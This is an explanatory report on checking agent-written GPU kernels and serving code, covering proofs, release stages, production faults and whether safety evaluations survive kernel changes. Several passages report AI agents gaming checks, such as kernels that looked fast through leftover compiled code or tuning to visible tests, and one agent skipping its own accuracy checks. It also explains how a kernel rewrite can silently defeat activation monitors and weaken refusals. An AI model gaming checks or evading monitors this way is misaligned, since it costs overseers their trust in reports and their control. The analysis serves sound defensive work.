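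The proofs exposed errors that checkers based on real numbers can't detect. One kernel implemented ReLU as "if y < 0, return 0, otherwise return y". Floating-point formats have both a positive and a negative zero, and this code leaves negative zero unchanged, whereas the reference turns it into positive zero. That difference rarely matters, but a softmax kernel had a more important one. It found the row's maximum with a CUDA function that ignores NaN, whereas the reference propagates NaN. GPT‑5.6 Terra made this mistake in all five attempts.

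Exact fp32 arithmetic also makes the order of addition part of the specification, so a kernel that regroups a sum fails even if it is as accurate as the reference. This excludes most of the rewrites that make kernels fast, though the researchers say they weren't trying to produce fast kernels. They also have to trust the program that translates CUDA into Lean. The translator turns the parallel kernel into a sequential one and assumes the original has no races, so the separate VerCors proof is necessary.

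The methods differ in what they treat as exact and in what they leave to trust:

| Method | Arithmetic | Kernels | What it takes for granted |
|---|---|---|---|
| VOLTA | Real numbers | 26 comparisons | Fixed shapes; all groups of threads behave like the first |
| RACER | Real numbers | 2,408 tried, 1,698 found equivalent | The reference; the tested shapes and settings |
| RESOLVE | Real numbers | 14 KernelBench kernels tried, 11 proved; also fused kernels | The simplified programs match the originals beyond the tests |
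| Lean and VerCors | fp32 | 30 problems, up to 22 fully proved | The translation from CUDA; both programs use the same exp |

Biberstein and colleagues' checker also ignores rounding. It was run on more kernels than any of these methods, but its results were inconclusive for many of them.

### Which method catches which fault

In the next table, "symbolic check" means a tool like RACER that runs every group of threads, and "proof" means a pair of proofs like those in Lean and VerCors. Each entry assumes the method can handle the kernel at all.

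| Fault | Tolerance test | FpSan | Memory sanitizer | Race sanitizer | Symbolic check | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong formula, large error | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Wrong formula, error within the tolerance | No | Usually | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Wrong at a single input value | Rarely | Rarely | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Write past the end of an array | Rarely | Rarely | Usually, if it happens in the test | No | Yes | Yes |
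| Total that doesn't start at zero | Sometimes | Sometimes | Yes, with initcheck | No | Yes | In principle |
| Missing barrier | Sometimes | Sometimes | No | Often, if the threads conflict in the test | Yes | Yes |
| Accumulator too coarse | Sometimes | Sometimes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Overflow or lost NaN | If the inputs trigger it | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Output left over from the reference run | No | No | Rarely | No | Yes | Yes |

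Proofs accept the fewest fast kernels of these methods, although their column looks best. A symbolic check combined with numerical tests covers most of the same faults and allows additions in any order. The numerical tests must then catch overflow and errors from low-precision accumulators, both of which depend on the size of the inputs. FpSan covers fewer faults than a symbolic check but can run on kernels that the checker cannot handle.

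### The case for requiring a proof

A proof over all inputs prevents any wrong kernel from passing within the range the proof covers, however many kernels an agent tries. The agent can write the proof too, because a separate program checks each step and rejects a false one. Two or three hours of work on each kernel is also a short time for a large service that will run it billions of times.

Proof tools often can't handle the newest kernels. Recent GPUs gain much of their speed by copying data in the background and by having 128 threads carry out one matrix instruction together. VOLTA doesn't support the signals that coordinate background copies. RACER supports some of these copies but rejected a fifth of all the kernels it received, for various reasons. The RESOLVE researchers couldn't simplify LUCE because it uses the 128-thread instructions, and their tools couldn't express how FlashMoE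 chooses experts. Formal models also tend to arrive late. For example, NVIDIA published a formal account of how its GPUs order memory accesses four years after outside researchers had worked out a first version by experiment.

Each of these proofs covers one fixed shape, but batch sizes and prompt lengths change constantly during serving. Engineers would have to check every shape that a kernel accepts, or restrict the kernel to a few. VOLTA and RACER also read only NVIDIA's instruction set, so they can't check kernels for Z.ai's Chinese accelerators or OpenAI's Jalapeño chip without new software.

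A rule that every production kernel must have a proof would therefore exclude many of the fastest kernels today. A more practical rule would require a race test on every kernel, which takes only a minute or two for a typical one, and a symbolic check on each kernel that a tool accepts. If the tool doesn't accept a kernel, engineers should treat it as unchecked and test it more heavily, with FpSan, awkward shapes and extreme values. Otherwise, an agent could avoid the check by using a feature that the tool doesn't support.

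## What is checked between a kernel test and live traffic

A race test, a symbolic check and a numerical test each run a kernel by itself, on inputs a tester has chosen. In service, the kernel runs alongside many others, on whatever requests arrive and often on several kinds of chip. Some faults appear only under those conditions. To find them, developers test the whole serving stack, then release a change in stages so that a fault reaches few users before someone notices it.

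### Why a kernel that passes alone can fail in service

The scheduler forms a new batch at every step, so a kernel may receive 37 requests of 37 different lengths, a combination that no test included. Errors that don't show up in short prompts can build up over long ones, like the precision fault that Z.ai's agent found in KDA. Requests also share memory. If a user cancels a request while another machine is still sending data for it, the data can be written to memory that has since been reassigned to another user.

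A cache can give a correct kernel the wrong data. Baseten's *Agentic kernels in production* describes an agent's change to an image model. The model runs twice at each step, once with the user's prompt and once with an empty or negative one, and part of the calculation is the same both times. The agent's code stores that part and reuses it in the second run. This works only if the stored result belongs to the current step, so the code first checks that both runs received the same object in memory. A mistake in that check would spoil the image even if every kernel were correct.

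Different chips need different settings. In *VibeServe*, Kamahori, Li and colleagues (2026) found that a table of matrix-multiplication settings used by SGLang listed an AMD chip with 256 compute units. Their own chip reported 228, so no entry matched and the program fell back on untuned kernels. A fallback like this only reduces speed, but it means that the kernel someone tested is not the one that runs. The compiler can cause a similar mismatch, because it may translate the same kernel differently after an update or when the surrounding operations change. A fault can then appear in code that nobody has edited.

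Speed also has to be measured in the full model. Baseten's agents rewrote seven kinds of kernel in the image model FLUX.2. The new kernels ran 1.24 to 4.6 times as fast as the old ones, but together they cut the model's latency by at most 2.8 per cent.

### The stages of a release

Developers differ in which of these stages they use and in what order.

| Stage | What happens | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
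| End-to-end comparison | Engineers run the old and new stacks on the same prompts and compare the outputs | Faults that need heavy load or unusual prompts |
| Task benchmarks | The new stack answers maths, coding or other questions with known answers | Rare faults, and mistakes from which the model recovers |
| Shadow traffic | The new stack receives copies of live requests, and the operator discards its replies | Wrong replies that no automatic check recognises |
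| Partial rollout | A small share of traffic, called the canary, goes to the new stack | Faults too rare to show in that share |
| Monitoring | Programs track errors, speed and signs of damaged text | Wrong replies that look normal |
| Rollback | The operator returns to the old version | Harm already done |

Whole replies are hard to compare because two correct stacks soon diverge when rounding leads them to pick different tokens from a near tie. Engineers can avoid this with teacher forcing, which means feeding both stacks the same fixed text and comparing the next token each predicts at every position. A disagreement at one position then doesn't affect the next.

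Shadow traffic gives the most realistic test that puts no user at risk, but it needs extra GPUs. With a coding agent, the operator also has to stop the shadow copy from running the commands in its replies, or every command would run twice. When rolling back, the operator has to empty the KV cache if the new kernels stored it in a different format, because the old kernels can't read it.

### Gates that the agent cannot edit

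An agent can't tamper with a test it has no permission to change. *Auto-Optim* (Somov, 2026) describes how HeyGen, an AI video company, had Claude Code speed up a video decoder, the network that turns a video model's internal numbers into frames. The agent could edit only one file. A separate program timed each version, compared its video with the original fp32 decoder's, and kept or undid the change.

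Over 18 experiments on one H100 GPU, decoding time fell from 14.47 to 4.79 seconds, a 3.02-fold speedup. The final video had a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 61.3 decibels, so its typical error was about 0.09 per cent of the full pixel range. A second agent with a fresh context repeated the test, measured 4.758 seconds, and found no stored outputs or special treatment of the test input.

The benchmark and its reference come from one fixed input, so the gate can't detect a fault that appears only at another resolution or length. HeyGen rewrote the agent's rules during the run, after the agent got stuck on improvements of less than 1 per cent, although Somov's title claims that no human was in the loop. The agent changed the number format and memory layout and restructured the code so that the compiler could fuse more of it, but it didn't write a kernel by hand.

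VibeServe, from the University of Washington, has its agents write a whole serving program for one model, one type of machine and one kind of traffic. The user supplies a slow reference implementation, a checking script and a speed test, which the agents can read but not change. An agent called the Implementer writes the code. The Accuracy Judge, which starts from a fresh context, then runs the checking script and reads the code for tricks such as storing complete replies to known prompts. A Performance Evaluator measures speed only after the Judge has passed the code. The system saves every accepted version as a checkpoint it can return to.

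In one task in *Let AI Agents Write Your Serving Stack with VibeServe* (2026), the agents served a model that mixes attention with layers that, like KDA, keep a fixed-size state. The first six rounds failed the accuracy gate while the agents built a cache for both the attention data and the fixed-size state. The paper notes that a mistake in such a cache corrupts replies without raising an error.

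Kamahori and colleagues also tried giving all three roles to one long-running agent. It repeatedly skipped its own accuracy and speed checks, and after 35 hours its server produced 617 tokens a second. The full system reached about 10,000 tokens a second in 25 hours, matching vLLM. The separate Judge is only one difference between the two set-ups, so it may not explain the whole gap.

The largest model tested with VibeServe had 397 billion parameters and ran on four AMD chips. Counting only replies that met the latency limits, VibeServe's server delivered 2,242 tokens a second, 2.33 times as many as a version of SGLang that VibeServe had first repaired and tuned. When VibeServe spent 105 hours on SGLang, the same time it had spent on its own server, the ratio fell to 1.37.

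Every accepted change to this server had to pass a numerical gate. With teacher forcing, the server had to choose the same token as the reference at 1,074 or more of 1,088 positions, and it had to match five complete replies. Allowing 14 disagreements is reasonable because near ties can cause them, but a bug that changed one token in a thousand would add only about one more, so it could easily pass.

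### Honest timing, and tests inside the serving program

Databricks found it easy to generate kernels but hard to know which to trust. In its system, Proteus, one kernel looked fast because it reused compiled code left over from an earlier attempt. Another seemed fast because it replayed all its steps with a single command, while the baseline launched each step separately. Proteus now clears leftover compiled code, times the kernel and the baseline the same way, and times the winners again. It also hides some of the tests, because one kernel had done well only on the input sizes in the visible set.

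It also flags speedups that the chip's memory and arithmetic units couldn't deliver, such as anything above 100 times. This check would have flagged the earlier softmax kernel with the 283-fold speedup, but not the one with a believable 1.741-fold speedup.

Databricks reports that its kernels for Qwen 3.5 122B, an open model, ran 1.8 to 5.2 times as fast as the best ones available in vLLM. The one kernel whose development it describes in detail reached a speedup of at most 1.6 times, perhaps against a different baseline. The winning version of that kernel is meant for batches of four. Specialised kernels need extra code to choose among them. If that code sends a batch of five to the kernel built for four, the service can fail even though each kernel passed its own tests.

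Baseten tests its kernels inside the serving program that will run them. Its agents profile a whole model and propose changes, and each candidate goes through a correctness check, a stand-alone timing test and tests that isolate its effect. The agents' changes cut the time per step by 42.3 per cent for Qwen-Image, an image model, from 245.6 to 141.8 milliseconds, and by 15.2 per cent for FLUX.2. The gains were smaller for language models, whose kernels engineers had already optimised heavily. Models such as MiniMax M3 produced up to 5.5 per cent more tokens per second.

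Some of Baseten's changes leave the output bit-for-bit identical, such as converting constant scaling factors once when the model loads instead of at every step. In another case, the fused kernel had to round at the same points as the old code to match its output exactly. Baseten does not state a tolerance for changes that alter the rounding.

| Pipeline | What the agents change | Main safeguard | Reported result |
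|---|---|---|---|
| HeyGen (Somov) | A video decoder | A frozen comparison with the original video | 3.02 times as fast |
| Proteus (Databricks) | Single kernels | Hidden tests and repeated timing | 1.8 to 5.2 times as fast |
| Baseten | Kernels and the steps around them | Tests inside the serving program | 42.3 and 15.2 per cent lower latency |
| VibeServe (Kamahori and colleagues) | A whole serving program | A read-only checker and a separate Judge | From parity with vLLM to 2.33 times a tuned SGLang |

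The first three results are vendors' own figures, and the fourth comes from academics who also measured their own system. HeyGen and the University of Washington have published their code, so others can repeat those tests. Neither these four accounts nor OpenAI's post about Sol describes shadow traffic, a partial rollout or monitoring after release, so the public evidence on agent-written serving code mostly covers what happens before live traffic.

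### Anthropic's faults of August 2025

Anthropic runs benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance measurements and spot checks on its changes, then tries them on small canary groups. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) explains how three overlapping faults escaped all of these checks.

The fault with the largest known reach was a routing error. From 5 August, some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for prompts of up to a million tokens, and the replies were worse. At first this affected 0.8 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August a routine load-balancing change sent many more short requests to the wrong servers, and the share reached 16 per cent in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30 per cent of the people who used Claude Code during this period had at least one message misrouted. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users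 got several poor replies in a row.

On 25 August Anthropic introduced a configuration error on its servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. The error occasionally made the servers give a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so an English reply could contain a Thai word, or a program could contain an obvious syntax error. Anthropic undid the change on 2 September. It doesn't say how many requests were affected by either this error or the compiler fault.

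The compiler fault is the closest of the three to a kernel rewrite gone wrong. Claude draws each token from the most likely candidates, so the server has to find these among probabilities spread over many chips. In December 2024 Anthropic noticed that its TPU servers sometimes dropped the most likely token at temperature zero, and added a workaround. It later traced the problem to the compiler, which ran some operations in fp32 and others in bf16. Suppose one step finds the highest probability to be 0.3012 in fp32, and another keeps only tokens that reach this maximum but reads their probabilities in bf16. The nearest bf16 number is 0.3008, which is below the maximum, so the most likely token is dropped.

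In late August 2025 Anthropic deployed a rewrite that fixed the precision problem, and removed the workaround because it no longer seemed necessary. The workaround had also prevented a bug from showing up in how the compiler handled a fast, approximate search for the top tokens. The search should make errors only among the least likely candidates, but it returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model set-ups.

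The code gave the right answer on an ordinary processor. On the TPU, the fault appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before and after it and whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic confirmed the bug in Claude Haiku 3.5 and thought it might have affected some requests to two other models. It then switched to an exact search, which was no longer much slower. A stand-alone test at a few batch sizes could easily have missed this bug. A proof about the source code could also have missed it, because the error arose when the compiler translated that code.

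Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic couldn't distinguish their reports from normal variation until late in the month. Its evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy controls also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. Afterwards, Anthropic developed evaluations that more reliably distinguish working versions from broken ones, and said it would run quality checks continuously on production systems.

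### GLM-5's damaged replies under load

Users of Z.ai's GLM-5 reported garbled text, repetition and rare characters, but ordinary tests couldn't reproduce the fault. Z.ai's servers handle hundreds of millions of coding-agent calls a day. Engineers saw the fault only after they had imitated the live system, adjusted the ratio of prefill to decoding machines and raised the load. Then 3 to 5 requests in every 10,000 went wrong. Z.ai described the fault in a post that TraeAI's *Scaling Pain* (2026) dates to 30 April 2026 and *Zhipu AI Reveals "Scaling Pain"* summarises.

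The main cause was a race condition between machines. Z.ai, like OpenAI, separates prefill from decoding, so the prefill machine sends KV cache data to the decoding machine. When a request stopped early, the decoding machine could give that request's cache space to a new request while the old data was still arriving, and that data overwrote part of the new request's cache. After the fix, the decoding machine waits to reuse the space until the prefill machine confirms that no write is in progress.

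A second race occurred when the server fetched cached data back into GPU memory and began computing before all of it had arrived. TraeAI, summarising a report by the Chinese outlet QbitAI, names the same two causes. The race detectors described earlier detect conflicts inside a kernel, so they wouldn't have found either race.

A load test finds such a fault only if it also checks the text of the replies. VibeServe's speed test for the AMD server ran up to 192 conversations at once. It would have passed a garbled reply of the right length, because it checked only for errors and for replies that were late, missing, empty or cut short.

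Z.ai now also uses its draft model to detect faults. If the cache contains the wrong data, the main model rejects most of the drafted tokens, and if the reply starts to repeat itself, the draft model predicts it almost perfectly. The server stops a reply of more than 128 tokens if the average accepted length falls below 1.4, and it stops any reply if the acceptance rate rises above 96 per cent. This check needs no reference and almost no extra computation, but it can't catch every fault. With the earlier bug that lowered the probability of "yes" from 0.7 to 0.5, the server still accepted 90 per cent of the drafted tokens.

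The summary puts the main fault's rate at more than 0.001 per cent before the repair and less than 0.0003 per cent after it. These figures, equal to 0.1 and 0.03 in 10,000, are hard to reconcile with the stress test's much higher rate of 3 to 5 in 10,000. The live servers may have been less busy than the test servers. The percentage signs may also be a mistake, since without them the figures would be 10 and 3 in 10,000.

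Neither the Anthropic post nor the accounts of the GLM-5 fault mention AI-written code, and no public report traces a fault in a live service to an AI-written kernel. This is only weak evidence that such kernels are safe, because companies seldom publish these details (Anthropic says it doesn't usually share so much) and a postmortem might not record who or what wrote the faulty line.

### How many requests it takes to see a rare fault

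Suppose that 4 requests in 10,000 go wrong, independently of one another. The chance that a test of 1,000 prompts shows no fault is

(1 − 0.0004)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.67.

The test therefore misses the fault about two times out of three. A tester needs about 7,500 prompts (3 divided by the fault rate) to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once.

| Fault rate | Chance that 1,000 prompts show nothing | Prompts for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it |
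|---|---|---|
| 8 in 1,000 | 0.03% | 370 |
| 4 in 10,000 | 67% | 7,500 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99% | 300,000 |

If 1,000 test prompts produce no faults, the tester can be 95 per cent confident only that the fault rate is below about 3 in 1,000. The result shows even less if the test machine is otherwise idle, because a fault that needs heavy load may never occur there, however many prompts the tester sends.

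The table's figures also hold only if someone recognises each bad reply. Anthropic's routing fault began at 8 in 1,000, a rate that a few hundred prompts should reveal, but a misrouted reply was merely worse than usual. On a benchmark where a model scores 80 per cent, the score would fall by 0.64 points if the fault made every affected answer wrong. With 1,000 independent questions, chance typically moves the score by about 1.3 points. The tester would need about 16,000 questions to make the fall twice as large as the noise. Teacher forcing on fixed text is much more sensitive, because it compares the two stacks token by token and removes the randomness of sampling.

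A partial rollout, or canary, supplies far more requests than a benchmark, but its alarm will sometimes go off for good replies. Suppose the alarm does this once in 1,000 requests and catches every bad reply, and a fault spoils about 4 replies in 10,000. In a canary of 10,000 requests, the alarm goes off about 10 times without the fault and 14 times with it, a difference that chance could easily produce. In a canary of a million, it goes off about 1,000 times without the fault and 1,400 times with it, which is a clear difference. To detect a fault like GLM-5's, the canary machines also have to be as busy as the rest of the fleet.

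## Whether a safety evaluation still holds after the kernels change

Before a developer releases a model, it measures how often the model answers harmful requests and whether the safeguards around it work. A staged rollout can show that new kernels run without obvious faults, but not that these earlier measurements still describe the model that users meet. The argument that they might not has four premises and a conclusion:

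1. The developer gathered its safety evidence while one set of kernels served the model.
2. Another set now serves the same weights to users.
3. The new kernels change some of the model's replies.
4. Such changes can affect refusals, safety classifiers or monitors that read the model's internal activations.
5. The evidence therefore doesn't carry over without a further check.

The conclusion is modest. It doesn't say that the model has become less safe, only that nobody knows until someone looks.

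### The same weights, different replies

Whether the first two premises hold depends on timing. If the new kernels are finished before the safety tests and the testers use the production stack, the evidence already covers those kernels. But a developer that keeps optimising after release will eventually serve the model with kernels that no evaluation used. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) notes that kernel choice can change a model's numerical results even when the stored weights stay the same.

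The third premise is false for a rewrite that leaves every output bit unchanged. It is true for most other rewrites, because rounding differences can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) measured how much this changes benchmark scores. They ran four models at temperature zero in the twelve combinations of GPUs and batch sizes mentioned earlier. The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy across the twelve combinations, in percentage points, for two of the models.

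| Model | Test | bf16 | fp16 | fp32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | AIME 2024 | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | MATH500 | 1.04 | 1.12 | 0.12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | AIME 2024 | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | MATH500 | 0.94 | 0.34 | 0.13 |

The 9.15-point variation on AIME 2024 amounts to fewer than three questions, because the test has only 30. On MATH500, which has 500 questions, the same model's score varied by about one point.

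The DeepSeek model varies more because it reasons at length before it answers, which gives it more chances to reach a near tie between two possible next words. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, "know" had a probability of 49.75 per cent in one run and "have" had 43.91 per cent. In another run, "have" led "know" by 46.65 per cent to 46.64. The standard deviation of the model's reply length on the AIME questions was about 9,200 tokens across set-ups in bf16, and zero in fp32.

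Yuan and colleagues changed the hardware and the batch size, not the kernels' source code. Two other works tested changes closer to a rewrite. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that switching only the attention backend, the set of kernels that compute attention, altered the generated text on 39 to 55 per cent of prompts. Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, compared five serving programs and patched a single kernel in one, LMDeploy. When two tokens have the same score, LMDeploy's kernel picks whichever its threads reach first. The patch made it pick the lower-numbered token, as PyTorch does. One model's accuracy on GPQA, a science test with 198 questions, then fell by 3.54 percentage points, or seven questions. Its accuracy on GSM8K, a maths test with 1,319 questions, hardly changed.

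Pape and colleagues found no numerical optimisation that consistently raised or lowered scores. Even when an optimisation left the average score exactly the same, some individual answers changed.

### Whether the changes reach refusals

Pape and colleagues also tried jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's refusals. On identical weights, the success rate against DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B differed by 8.9 percentage points between serving programs. This is poor evidence about kernels because the programs differ in other ways too. Two of them add a hidden token at the start of this model's prompt, and one of those two penalises repeated words by default. These settings explained much of the largest gap in maths scores, but Pape and colleagues didn't trace the jailbreak gap to a cause.

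Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, isolates a numerical cause better. He sent the same prompts to three models of one to three billion parameters at batch sizes from 1 to 32. With automatic scoring, 0.51 per cent of the safety labels changed, compared with 0.14 per cent of the labels on ordinary knowledge and reasoning questions. Kadadekar then read 63 of the changed cases and judged only 17 to be real changes of behaviour. In most of the others, the model had phrased its refusal differently. The corrected safety rate is about 0.16 per cent, though it depends on one person's reading.

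In a larger comparison of 15 models, safety labels were no more likely to change than other labels. The rate ranged from zero to 2.39 per cent, and the models whose text changed most under batching also changed their refusals most. Responses changed from answers to refusals 159 times and from refusals to answers 81 times.

Kadadekar's last experiment comes closest to testing kernels. He took 55 prompts whose labels had seemed to depend on the batch and reran them with vLLM's standard kernels and with its batch-invariant ones. With the standard kernels, 22 labels still changed, all of them on safety prompts. With the batch-invariant kernels, no labels or text changed. The order of addition can therefore determine whether a small model refuses. Because he picked the 55 prompts for their sensitivity, the 22 changes can't be used to estimate how often this happens. The experiment tested only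 whether each set of kernels gives the same answer at different batch sizes, not whether the model refuses less often with one set than with the other.

None of these studies measures a model's safety behaviour before and after a kernel rewrite, and no published study seems to have done so for Sol's kernels or any others. Premise 4 rests on evidence from related work, nearly all of it on models far smaller than those agents now optimise.

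### Classifiers and monitors

Many developers also screen requests and replies with a safety classifier, which is often a language model itself. If an agent rewrites the classifier's kernels, classifications near the threshold can flip, just as refusals can.

A kernel rewrite can also break monitors that read activations, the numbers passed between a model's layers. A simple monitor computes a weighted sum of the activations at one layer and raises an alarm if the sum exceeds a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 5 and a certain harmful request scores 8. A rewrite then saves a step by moving a constant factor of 2 out of that layer's output and into the next calculation. The model's replies stay the same, bit for bit, because multiplying by 2 causes no rounding. But the stored activations are half as large, so the request scores 4 and the monitor raises no alarm. Premise 4 can therefore hold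 where premise 3 fails, and a test of the replies alone would miss the failure. Fusing kernels can also remove a monitor's input altogether, because a fused kernel may never write it to memory, though that failure is easy to notice.

Few studies have measured monitors that read a model's activations. *Silent Alarm* (2026) proposes a protocol for comparing how models represent danger internally at different levels of quantisation (the conversion of stored numbers to a coarser format). *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) examined a direction in the activations that earlier research had linked to refusal. Quantisation moved the activations along this direction in two models whose refusals changed, but also in versions whose refusals didn't. A shifted reading is therefore a reason to recalibrate the monitor, but it doesn't by itself show that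 the model behaves differently.

### Deliberate loss of precision

Most research on how numerical changes affect safety is about quantisation. Its results don't carry over to an algebraically equivalent rewrite that keeps the number formats, but they show how large a numerical change has to be to affect a model's refusals, and what that effect looks like.

Kaya compared three chat models of three to four billion parameters with quantised copies. One test used 562 harmful requests, each with the first eight tokens of a compliant reply already in place, which the model had to continue or break off. Copies with 8-bit weights wrote different text from the originals for most prompts. A judge model's verdict on whether the reply was harmful changed for 9.6, 10.1 and 3.0 per cent of the prompts, depending on the model. About as many verdicts changed in one direction as in the other, so the overall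 rate of harmful replies moved by only 0.7 to 1.2 percentage points, which is within the range of chance.

Two of the models behaved differently at 4 bits. The share of replies that the judge called harmful rose from 18.0 to 24.2 per cent in Qwen2.5-3B. In a second test, with 400 jailbreak prompts and no words supplied, the share of prompts that Llama-3.2-3B complied with fell from 45.0 to 34.8 per cent.

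*Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) found the same pattern in the refusal of harmless requests. The average refusal rate across all the models barely changed, from 18.6 per cent at 16 bits to 19.1 per cent at 4 bits, but the rate rose by 22.4 percentage points in one model and fell by 15.2 in another. None of the changes at 8 bits was significant.

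Z.ai's mixed-format cache makes a third kind of quantisation relevant, which reduces the precision of the KV cache but not of the weights. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) counted refusals of 320 harmful requests. The last column gives the share of the original refusals that became answers after quantisation.

| Model | Bits in the cache | Refused before | Refused after | Refusals lost |
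|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 | 65.3% | 64.4% | 2.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | 65.3% | 65.0% | 5.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3 | 65.3% | 76.6% | 12.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | 65.3% | 34.7% | 72.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 4 | 35.6% | 33.4% | 20.2% |

Mistral now answered a fifth of the requests it had previously refused, but its overall refusal rate fell by only about two points because it also refused nearly as many requests that it had previously answered.

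Some changes to serving go further and skip part of the computation. A mixture-of-experts model, for example, can run faster if each token is sent to fewer experts. *SafeStart* (Baghaei Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues, 2026) reports that keeping about two-thirds of the selected experts sped up decoding by 15 to 28 per cent at a batch size of eight, while accuracy on a general knowledge test fell by less than two points. However, under a jailbreak that tells the model not to refuse, one model answered 65.0 per cent of harmful requests, up from 46.6 per cent. Three of nine models became significantly more compliant with harmful requests, and two became safer. An agent that may change anything as long as benchmark accuracy holds could find this shortcut, which would pass an ordinary accuracy check.

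### The objection from ordinary variation

Ordinary serving already causes about as much numerical variation as a careful kernel rewrite would. Batch sizes change from moment to moment, routers send the same prompt to different chips, and engineers have replaced kernels for years without a new safety review each time. If a rounding difference were enough to invalidate a safety evaluation, ordinary serving would already invalidate every evaluation, whether or not an agent had rewritten the kernels.

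Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues reran unmodified models with the same kernels but with the prompts in a different order. The share of harmful requests that a model answered changed by up to 2.75 percentage points, or 13 of 472 requests. If a kernel rewrite changed this share by two points, the effect could not be distinguished from that noise.

A safety evaluation estimates how often a model answers harmful prompts, so it can still hold after new kernels change individual replies. Suppose a model answers 100 of 10,000 harmful prompts, and new kernels change the outcome for 40 of them. If 20 refusals become answers and 20 answers become refusals, the model still answers 100. If 35 refusals become answers and only 5 answers become refusals, it answers 130. The second case is a consistent shift, because a split at least that uneven would occur by chance only about once in 700,000 tries if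 each change were equally likely to go either way.

Batch effects vary from request to request, so an evaluation run under realistic load averages over them and already includes them in its result. A new kernel, however, stays the same for all users until the next release. If it happens to make the model more likely to answer rather than refuse, that bias will not average out over more traffic.

In his main experiment, Kaya compared the errors that 4-bit rounding had made in the weights with other errors of the same size, either the same ones shuffled or random ones. Individually, these substitutes shifted the models' behaviour by up to several points in either direction, but their average effect was close to zero. Reversing the sign of the real errors reversed the estimated shift, and scaling them scaled it nearly in proportion. This suggests the effect was specific to those errors rather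 than common to all errors of that size. One common 4-bit format, llama.cpp's Q4_K_M, shifted neither model's behaviour.

A rewritten kernel's rounding errors are probably more benign than those from 4-bit quantization. They are much smaller, provided the number formats stay the same. They also vary from prompt to prompt because they depend on the numbers being added, while an error in a weight is the same for every prompt. Neither reason holds if the kernel has a fault. A bf16 total that sticks at 256 is always too low, and a precision fault like the one in Z.ai's KDA merges grows with the length of the prompt. Kaya capped replies at 128 tokens and Kadadekar's models had a 2,048-token context window, so neither could have detected a problem that appears only in long conversations.

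The appeal to past practice is weaker, because a clean record shows little if nobody measured refusals when kernels changed. At least one developer, Anthropic, includes safety evaluations in its checks on changes. The objection does show that a full safety review after every kernel change would be disproportionate, but the argument's conclusion requires only a check that can detect a consistent shift.

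### How many prompts it takes

For rare failures, that check is larger than most safety benchmarks. Suppose the model gave a harmful answer to 1.0 per cent of a class of prompts under the old kernels, and the developer wants to notice if the rate has risen to 1.5 per cent. The usual formula for the number of prompts per version is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The 1.96 keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real rise. With p₁ = 0.010 and p₂ = 0.015,

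n = 7.84 × (0.0099 + 0.0148) / 0.000025 ≈ 7,700.

The developer would need about 163,000 prompts for each version to detect a rise to 1.1 per cent. With the 472 requests that Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues used, this kind of test could reliably detect a rise only if the rate reached nearly 4 per cent.

The formula assumes that the two versions answer separate sets of prompts. Giving both the same prompts usually helps, because only the prompts on which they differ then carry information. If d is the share of prompts whose outcome changes, the number needed is roughly

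n = 7.84 × d / (p₂ − p₁)².

If 0.6 per cent of prompts go from refusal to answer and 0.1 per cent go the other way, d is 0.007 and about 2,200 prompts are enough to detect the half-point shift. If outcomes change as often as they did in Kaya's 8-bit copy of Qwen2.5-3B, where d was 0.096, detecting the same shift takes about 30,000 prompts. Random changes don't bias the average, but they make a consistent shift harder to detect. This is a practical reason to use deterministic kernels during an evaluation, even if they are too slow for production.

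A model's behaviour may have changed even if the test finds no significant difference, so the developer also has to state the largest shift it would accept and show that the plausible range lies within that margin. Kaya used a margin of 5 points, and Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues used 3. Those margins suit jailbreak tests in which a model complies with a third or more of the prompts. If the failure rate is 1 per cent, a margin of 3 points would allow it to quadruple.

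### Comparing probabilities instead of replies

Comparing token probabilities under teacher forcing detects a change with far fewer prompts than comparing labels such as "refused" and "answered". If the probability of a refusal falls from 90 to 80 per cent, a test at temperature zero records no change, but comparing the probabilities shows the shift with a single prompt.

The comparison should focus on the start of the reply. When Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues ran all the experts for the prompt and the first generated token, and fewer after that, at most 0.9 points of the increase in harmful answers remained. The comparison also has to use harmful prompts, because a general test of text quality can fail to show a change in how the model responds to them. When Kaya applied half of the actual error from 4-bit quantization to Llama-3.2-3B, the model's predictions of harmless text barely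 changed, but its rate of compliance with jailbreak prompts fell by 5.8 points.

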